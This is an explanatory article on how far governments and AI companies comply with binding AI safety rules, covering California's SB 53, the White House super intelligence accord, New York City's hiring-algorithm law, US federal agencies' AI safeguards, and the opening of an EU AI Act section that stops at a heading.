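# Compliance with binding AI safety obligations and court orders by governments and AI companies

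## What makes a safety obligation binding and how compliance is measured

Compliance with AI safety obligations is the extent to which governments and AI companies do what binding rules, court orders and signed agreements require. Most of the rules on advanced AI are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California's governor signed the first US state law aimed at the most capable models in September 2025. Rules on hiring software and facial recognition are older, so there is more evidence of how companies and agencies responded to them.

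A safety obligation is binding if a court or authority can enforce it, whereas a public promise that neither can enforce as such is a voluntary commitment. In 2025, a company that published a plan for keeping its AI models from causing a catastrophe and then ignored it would mostly have risked its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own plan and recover up to $1 million per violation, under the section of the state's frontier AI law (SB 53) reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A plan can become binding in this way without any change to its text. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of the law codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow.

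### Where binding duties come from

Binding duties in this field have four sources.

| Source of the duty | Who can enforce it | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whoever the statute names: an attorney general, a regulator, sometimes private people | Lawsuit, civil penalty, injunction |
| Regulator's order | The regulator, if necessary with a court's help | Fine, periodic penalty, court action |
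| Court order | The court, usually at the request of the party that won the order | Contempt, periodic penalty |
| Signed agreement with an authority | The authority that signed | Lawsuit, or the power that brought the company to the table |

Enforcement of a statute depends heavily on who may sue. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, only the attorney general may sue for penalties over a broken safety plan. But an employee who works on safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting them can sue without waiting for the state. A suit can also rest on a statute that doesn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 under general law on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

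A regulator's order applies a general power to a named party. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its existing powers to open an investigation of several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

Signed agreements differ from the other obligations because the company consents to the duty, usually because the authority holds something the company needs. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states oversee nonprofits such as the one that controls it. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) explained in September that OpenAI needed their approval to convert its for-profit arm into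 a public benefit corporation. The company gave its undertakings in late October.

A court can enforce these duties with an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency injunction that a judge can grant before hearing the whole case. California wants an injunction in its suit against OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the state's request that a judge make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

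Contempt is a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order, and it can bring fines or other sanctions. To get that finding, the party that won the order normally has to return to court and show that the other side broke it.

A civil penalty is a sum that a court or regulator imposes for a past breach of the law, without a criminal conviction. A periodic penalty is owed for each day or each breach while the disobedience continues, often up to a cap. A Dutch court, for example, can set the daily sum in the order itself, so the company knows in advance what each further day will cost.

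### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which are described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, as would an independent external auditor or evaluator. A board committee would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems reported.

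The AI Responsibility Accord resembles a signed agreement with an authority in form, but no company's legal position depends on keeping it, and the law firm Baker Botts noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The text leaves open that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) grouped it with the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden brokered with AI companies in 2023.

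The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January as well. These dates make the accord easier to check, provided that the companies disclose what they have done, but they do not make it enforceable. A company that hires no auditor by the deadline will have publicly broken its commitment, but neither the White House nor a court will be able to fine it under the accord.

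The line between binding and voluntary commitments is less clear than the definitions suggest. A signatory that falsely told its customers it had built the controls it had committed to might well face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law. Its legal duty would be only not to mislead them, which it could satisfy by saying nothing about the controls.

Government pressure can make it hard for companies to refuse a rule that is not legally binding. The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute, argues that a separate federal framework for releasing new frontier models is "voluntary" in name only, because the president in effect decides when companies may release them. If so, companies have a strong reason to obey, though it is hard to see what duty a court could enforce against one that refused. The institute also objects that the White House has not made the framework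 public. Outsiders cannot measure compliance without the text.

### Formal compliance, substantive compliance and effectiveness

Suppose that a law requires AI firms to publish a procedure for handling safety incidents by 1 March. On 27 February, a firm publishes a procedure that calls for a weekly review of system logs and a drill every six months. The firm never reviews the logs or holds a drill, and it has no incidents over the following year.

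The firm has achieved formal compliance, which means doing what the text of the obligation demands. It has not achieved substantive compliance, which means providing the protection lawmakers intended, because its staff were no better prepared for an incident than before. Effectiveness is whether the obligation reduced harm. The year without an incident is not evidence of effectiveness, because the procedure played no part in it. Conversely, a firm might run every drill and still suffer an incident that no drill could have prevented.

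The gap between formal and substantive compliance depends partly on how an obligation is drafted. Under SB 53 a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety plan, so the hypothetical firm's neglect would breach that wording. But because the developer writes its own plan, it could promise little, keep those promises, and satisfy much of the text without protecting anybody. Brookings raises a similar worry that the reports developers must publish with new models may gradually become boilerplate.

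The implementation gap is the difference between what an obligation requires by a given date and what the government or company has done by then. The invented firm has no gap if it was required only to publish, and a large one if it was required to publish and implement.

### Ways of measuring compliance

Counting published documents takes the least work of any method, but it would record the invented firm as compliant. A researcher with a list of firms can do the count online in a few days, and another researcher can repeat it.

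An auditor would catch that firm by asking for the drill records. But audits cost more, and their value depends on what the auditor may see and which standard applies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the White House accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two signatories could therefore receive clean reports after quite different examinations.

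Testers can check compliance with some obligations by using the product, without relying on the company's documents. If a court has forbidden a company to let its chatbot produce a certain kind of image, a tester can ask the chatbot for one and see what it returns. The result applies only to the account, country and day of the test, and prompting can't show whether the company met internal obligations such as holding staff drills.

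Court filings can reveal material that a company would not have volunteered, but a complaint is written by the company's opponent. California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company answered the state's subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relayed a report by the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published a technical report and an independent one. Until a court rules, the filing is evidence only of what the state alleges, though it can help investigators decide where to look.

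### The denominator problem

The denominator of a compliance rate often matters more than the numerator, though people tend to argue about the numerator. In a hypothetical city with 200 firms, 40 use a certain kind of software, and a law obliges those 40 to publish a yearly report. Eight of them do. The regulator inspects ten of the 40, mostly large firms it already knows, and finds that six have published.

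| Denominator | Firms | Firms with a report | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms in the city | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Firms in scope | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Firms checked | 10 | 6 | 60% |

All three percentages are correct. The second is the one most people have in mind, but it is the hardest to obtain because it requires knowing which firms use the software. An outsider can see that eight firms published reports and 192 have nothing on their websites, but can't distinguish the 160 that are exempt from the 32 that are in breach. The outsider can only conclude that the true rate lies between 4%, if the law covers every firm, and 100%, if it covers only the eight that published.

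Real laws on advanced AI have this problem on a smaller scale. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers "approximately five to eight companies" as large frontier developers. If five of them published a safety plan, the compliance rate would be 100% if the law covers five companies and 62.5% if it covers eight. The denominator also varies by duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that all frontier developers must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan. California's legislators seem to have seen the difficulty, since they told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers.

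Confidentiality also makes compliance harder to measure. Developers send their reports of critical safety incidents to a state office, and AGORA's text of the act exempts those reports from California's public records law. The office is to publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. So a covered developer that has announced no incident may have had none, reported one in confidence, or broken the law by not reporting one. There are decent security reasons for keeping these reports private, but doing so prevents the public from computing a compliance rate for one of the act's more important duties.

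### How the cases were chosen

Each of the nine cases or pairs of cases below involves a legally binding duty, a date or order against which to check conduct, and some record that does not come solely from the party under the duty. Safety is used here in a broad sense that includes hiring algorithms and facial recognition, where the record is longer.

Visible disputes over-represent failure because most of them came to notice when somebody complained, sued or investigated. A company that promptly obeys an order gives reporters little to write about and its lawyers no reason to file anything further. The share of failures among visible disputes is therefore a poor guide to the share among all binding obligations. New York City's hiring law is a partial exception, because researchers counted compliance across a whole set of employers, including those nobody had complained about. Undiscovered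 breaches create a bias in the other direction, because they never become disputes, and no one knows how many there are.

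## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the software that employers use to screen job applicants and choose whom to promote. The city enacted it in 2021, delayed its start twice, and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 through the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and tries to count how many employers obeyed it.

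### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These are tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other evidence.

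Whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the software, which applicants can't tell from the online form. Suppose a company ranks applicants by a software score, an interview and years of experience, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The law covers the software because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the company gives all three equal weight, the same software falls outside the law, unless someone uses the score to overrule the other two.

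An employer with a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and it tells candidates that they may ask for an alternative process. But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide an alternative unless another law requires one, as disability law may.

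The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further.

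Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to DCWP's guidance, employers need not act on the results of an audit. The company with the ratio of 0.7 could publish it, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though it might lose a discrimination case under another law. The law's drafters relied on publicity instead, expecting applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to demand fairer tools from their vendors.

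The rules let auditors leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules also don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm or interpret the evidence. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and calculate different ratios for the same tool.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues give the minimum as $500, while the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reports that DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375. It is unclear from the statute whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so an employer can't easily work out what a breach would cost. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law.

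### The search of 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched employers' public websites for an audit report and a notice about the tool, the two things the law requires employers to show the public or candidates. They also recorded how easily an ordinary applicant could find and use them. Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and the consumer group Consumer Reports led the study.

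Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report (4.6%) and 13 had posted a notice (3.3%). At least five employers had therefore posted an audit but no notice that the investigators could find. They may still have complied, because the law lets an employer send the notice to applicants by email or post.

The other 373 employers may have broken the law or may have had no duty under it, and a website can't show which, so the study doesn't support a failure rate of about 95%. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the rule applies. *Null Compliance* stresses that the term describes what the public knows, not a halfway position between obeying and disobeying.

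The denominator problem arises here because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law does not require anyone to register a tool or to record publicly why an employer considers a tool exempt, and it provides no formal way to challenge that decision. DCWP also does not keep a central collection of audits, so a researcher has to check employers' websites one by one.

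Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new industry, or may have an audit and have chosen to keep it private. It may also have sent a notice directly to applicants, or posted the document where the investigators didn't find it. Some of these are plainly breaches. For example, an employer that keeps using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor is breaking the law. An employer that decides its tool is exempt may be right or wrong.

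If 90% of covered employers had posted an audit, the law could have covered only 20 of the 391 employers. Surveys of employers suggest that AI is common in recruitment and spreading quickly, so 20 seems too low. But those surveys count many kinds of software, including programs that only schedule interviews, and Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for use of the tools that Local Law 144 covers. Compliance was probably poor, but nobody can calculate the rate from these data.

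Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk. A low impact ratio on a company's website gives a rejected applicant, or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a reason to look into discrimination. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500 under Local Law 144 ($1,500 a day), and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues therefore see a strong incentive for what they call deliberate ignorance, or avoiding information that could be used against the company.

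Employers with poor results may now have even less reason to post them. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a hiring practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without any intent to discriminate. New York courts had mostly accepted such claims already. The amendment also gives employers a reason to test their tools privately and correct them.

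Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results could also have kept them private, or given the tool slightly less weight in hiring decisions and declared it exempt from the law. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the pattern. Because the ratios come from 18 employers, all of which chose to publish, they are very weak evidence about the tools other employers use.

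### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had relied on complaints to decide where to investigate. The auditors tested this system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. They also found the instructions on DCWP's website unclear. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the auditors made 12 test calls and that three were routed correctly. If so, the percentage is a rough estimate from a small sample, but callers clearly could not rely on 311 to reach the department.

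DCWP told the City Council, in testimony on a bill about automation, that it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. It described its approach as "education-first" and said it had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights advocates. The lack of complaints is not reassuring, because most applicants can't tell whether a covered tool assessed them, and the test calls suggest that many who tried to report a breach would not have succeeded.

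The auditors also rechecked DCWP's review of the bias audits that 32 companies had posted. DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases in the same material.

The auditors counted 17 potential issues, which they had no power to rule violations. One company may account for several of them, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. But the comparison is strong evidence that the department's reviewers missed potential issues. The Comptroller found that the reviewers had not used the department's formal "Enforcement Workbook" and had not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations. DCWP had asked that office for help when it wrote the rules, because hiring technology was outside its usual field.

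In its reply, the city agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCWP agreed to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". Interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because they are the only ones of these measures that could show how much weight an employer gives a score.

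### Changes in 2026

DCWP has changed since the period the Comptroller examined. Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450. In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases.

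The department can also win large sums. In September 2026, the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws, and to set up a monitoring system that lets workers send trip information directly to the department. That case concerned pay, and workers know what they were paid and can complain if it is too little, but a rejected job applicant usually has no comparable record to base a complaint on.

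Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that companies that break the law are responsible even if they relied on an algorithm. This could stop employers from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software vendors, which is a concern under Local Law 144 because most employers lease their tools and the city has no power over developers based elsewhere. It would not affect an employer that says the law doesn't cover its tool.

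The mayor has also proposed the POWER Act, which would let individuals, workers and nonprofits sue over a broad range of unlawful business practices. If the final text covers hiring software, applicants could sue without waiting for DCWP to act. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Neither measure requires employers to disclose which tools they have judged to be exempt.

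### Evasion, narrow scope or weak enforcement

Deliberate evasion has the least direct evidence of the three explanations. Employers had a motive to hide poor results and little reason to fear being caught, so some probably did hide them. But neither the students nor the Comptroller's auditors could check what happened inside a company that posted nothing. The potential breaches the auditors found were in documents that companies had made public, which looks more like carelessness or confusion than concealment.

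There is much better evidence of weak enforcement. Misrouted calls and missed problems in 32 reviews are failures of the department, and the drafting of the law doesn't excuse them, because an official needs no special powers to notice that something is missing from a posted audit. But the Comptroller's findings can't explain why 373 employers in the student survey posted no audit. According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed audits that companies had posted, so even perfect reviewers would have learned nothing about a company that hadn't posted one.

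The more basic problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. This lets them lawfully avoid its requirements, and it weakens enforcement because applicants can't report a breach they can't recognise. *Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has not established an effective auditing regime. Because the law doesn't clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent, employers, vendors and auditors have ended up deciding what it means in practice.

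Nobody yet knows how much of the low count comes from lawful exemption and how much from breach. DCWP could find out by asking a random sample of employers with no posted audit to show how they use their hiring software. The department may not be able to compel them to answer. WilmerHale describes a subpoena power in connection with the city's general consumer protection law, but Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate proactively. If they are right, an employer that nobody has complained about could refuse to take part, and the City Council would have to change the law before anyone could calculate a compliance rate.

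## US federal agencies and their own AI rules

US federal agencies judge for themselves whether the strictest AI rules apply to them, much as New York employers do with their hiring tools. Those employers never have to reveal which tools they consider exempt, but federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses and mark the riskier ones. This gives outsiders a total against which to measure compliance, although it relies on the agencies' own reporting.

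### The orders and memoranda

Most of the detailed rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management.

| Instrument | Date | Main duty | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | Agencies list their AI uses every year | Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2022 |
| AI in Government Act | December 2020 | OMB issues guidance; agencies publish plans to follow it | Still in force |
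| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | OMB writes new guidance within 150 days; agencies hire AI specialists | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Memorandum M-24-10 | March 2024 | Agencies adopt safeguards for risky uses by 1 December 2024 | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | Agencies adopt safeguards for "high-impact" uses by 3 April 2026 | Still in force |

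The rules changed less under the new president than readers might infer from the table. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that OMB kept the inventories, agencies' chief AI officers and many of the safeguards. OMB also merged two categories of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the merged category as narrower.

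### The record up to 2025

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, is an early count of what agencies had done. They listed each action required by Executive Order 13960, the AI in Government Act and a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and counted an action as implemented only if they could verify it from public information.

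Fewer than 40% of the requirements passed that test. Of the agencies examined, 88% had not published a required plan identifying their powers to regulate AI, and about half had not published an AI inventory. Some agencies may have done internal work without announcing it, so the 40% figure could understate what they did. Unannounced work would not satisfy the inventory requirement, however, because agencies with AI to list had to publish their inventories.

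The early inventories were often poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 20 from fiscal year 2022. It found that only five gave complete information for every use, and that two included software the agencies later decided wasn't AI.

Agencies have since disclosed many more AI uses. They reported roughly 700 in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, and about 3,600 in 2025. Some of the increase reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed mainly to listing research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

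### What M-25-21 requires

OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), on 3 April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, including effects on people's access to jobs, housing, credit and public services. AI that meets this definition is high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

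Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag suspicious claims. If officials stop payments largely because of the flag, the model is high-impact. If an official investigates each flagged claim from scratch, the office can argue that the investigation is the principal basis for any decision. The same software can therefore be classified differently depending on how officials use it, as it can under New York's law.

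The memorandum lists purposes for which AI is presumed high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. They include fraud detection in government services, patient diagnosis, facial recognition in law enforcement and the screening of job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must then publish a summary of the reasons, unless law or policy prevents it.

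For each high-impact use, an agency must adopt seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights;
- monitor it for harmful effects and changes in performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
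- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had 365 days to document all seven practices. If a high-impact use still does not comply with them, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

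Full compliance with OMB's AI guidance would still leave some risks uncovered. A GAO expert panel identified ten privacy challenges in using AI, and the guidance fully addressed two of them, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026).

### What agencies had done by the deadline

The 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact AI uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards. But agencies started publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline, so the figure doesn't show how many uses missed it. An agency may also have adopted a safeguard but not recorded it.

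For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies about the AI risk management deadline. The main agencies described in the article had uneven results.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed all the compliance fields; took four uses out of deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended uses that fell short |
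| NASA | 1 | Claimed to have proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | 2 | Recorded no established appeal process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement |
| Energy | 2 deployed before the update | Reclassified both as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Not stated | Did not sort its uses by risk; said it had ended none for non-compliance |
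| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated count | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, including those not yet deployed. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them and still completed its entries, which makes it hard to argue that the task was impossible. NASA had only one and did not complete its entry. However, the Veterans Affairs entries are the department's own account of its safeguards, and they can't show whether its tests were any good.

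The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), and the other three had assessments completed under older guidance. Staff said they had checked data quality, but they had testing records for only one of the five uses.

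These five uses were selected from an inventory of 225, so the results don't give a rate for the IRS as a whole. But they do show that the missing paperwork was not just an error in the public inventory. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to complete them or stop using the AI.

### Reclassification, pilots and waivers

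The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. The department had more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that DHS had retired some, including a score that immigration officers had used since 2019 to estimate whether a person might abscond.

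Agencies also reclassified other AI tools so that the high-impact rules no longer applied to them. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although DHS had said that the tool became operational in September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

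Those entries also show why a complete inventory is weak evidence of safety, since an agency can formally comply by writing "in-progress" in every field. GAO concluded in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

Agencies that reclassify a use aren't necessarily evading the rules. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant may well not be a principal basis for any decision about the public. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those previously flagged as risky kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. For more than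 half of the downgrades, they reasoned that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The 2025 inventories also contain 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact but then determined were not. Counting them would have raised the high-impact total by a quarter. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would subject many minor tools to the full set of safeguards.

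In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). This is consistent with M-25-21 if officials decide on other grounds. If they mostly accept the software's ranking, the memorandum's presumption that the AI is high-impact should apply. A rejected applicant cannot easily find out which happened.

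With these alternatives available, agencies have had little need for waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. FedScoop identified a single waiver in use, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. The low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements, because relabelling a tool removes the requirements altogether and needs no annual renewal.

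### Why agencies fell short

Staff shortages are the most common explanation. In 2024, agencies posted 318 job listings that mentioned AI skills, and Brookings counted only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. Many specialists hired during the Biden years were still on probation when the workforce cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left. Agencies also told GAO that they lacked experts who could evaluate AI systems (Collins, 2026, *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*).

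Cuts can directly undermine the safeguards. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes the claim in the title to an Agriculture Department IT official. M-25-21 doesn't require a person to approve every output, but an agency is supposed to stop a high-impact use if it doesn't have enough people to supervise it.

There is less evidence on the role of money. Brookings found that some senior officials who might be interested in AI had no funds to divert from more urgent work, and that agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. But Brookings was explaining why agencies adopt AI slowly, and a lack of money excuses that better than it excuses running AI tools without safeguards.

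Unclear responsibility contributed to at least two cases. IRS managers said that as of July 2026 they were still waiting for the Treasury to tell them how to implement the memorandum. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although it had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021. Its officials had believed until 2023 that they had nothing to report. *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026) reports that they listed 21 uses in 2024 but kept the list internal, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. GAO told the agency to decide who was responsible for reporting, and the agency agreed.

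Changes of administration and shutdowns account for some of the delay. The Small Business Administration paused its AI uses in March 2025 to check them against new executive orders. A 43-day shutdown in late 2025 delayed the inventories, and DHS was in a partial shutdown when the April deadline passed. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, points out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. The requirements changed only moderately over those two years.

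### Who can compel an agency

OMB has the clearest authority. It can demand an agency's records and review its compliance, and the memorandum requires the agency to stop any non-compliant use. But the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that continues. OMB also has a conflicting task, because the same memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster. The president could order an agency to comply or could dismiss its head, so enforcement depends on how much the White House cares about the safeguards.

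GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and recommend, but neither can order an agency to switch off a tool. They also depend on access to records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO reviewed the Department of Government Efficiency's access to data at six agencies and couldn't establish whether staff had followed security rules. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. The review did not concern the AI rules, but auditors checking a high-impact use would face the same problem if an agency refused to hand over its tests.

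Congress can make a recommendation legally binding or attach conditions to an agency's funding. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress in *Artificial Intelligence* to consider directing the Defense Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. But a statute alone may not be enough. The Small Business Administration took more than three years to publish an inventory after Congress required one.

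M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so people affected by a high-impact use have no right to enforce it. If an agency stopped someone's benefits because of an untested model, that person would have to sue under another law, such as one guaranteeing a fair procedure.

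## EU governments and the Commission under the AI Act

All 27 governments in the European Union had to appoint AI regulators by 2 August 2025. The number of parties bound by the duty is therefore certain, unlike under New York's hiring law, and no government can avoid the duty by reclassifying itself. But counts of how many governments complied still disagree, because they use different definitions of appointing a regulator.

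The AI Act is a regulation, the kind of EU law that applies directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own version. But a national agency usually needs a national law before it can inspect or fine a company, so much of the Act's enforcement depends on decisions made in the 27 member states.

### What Article 70 required

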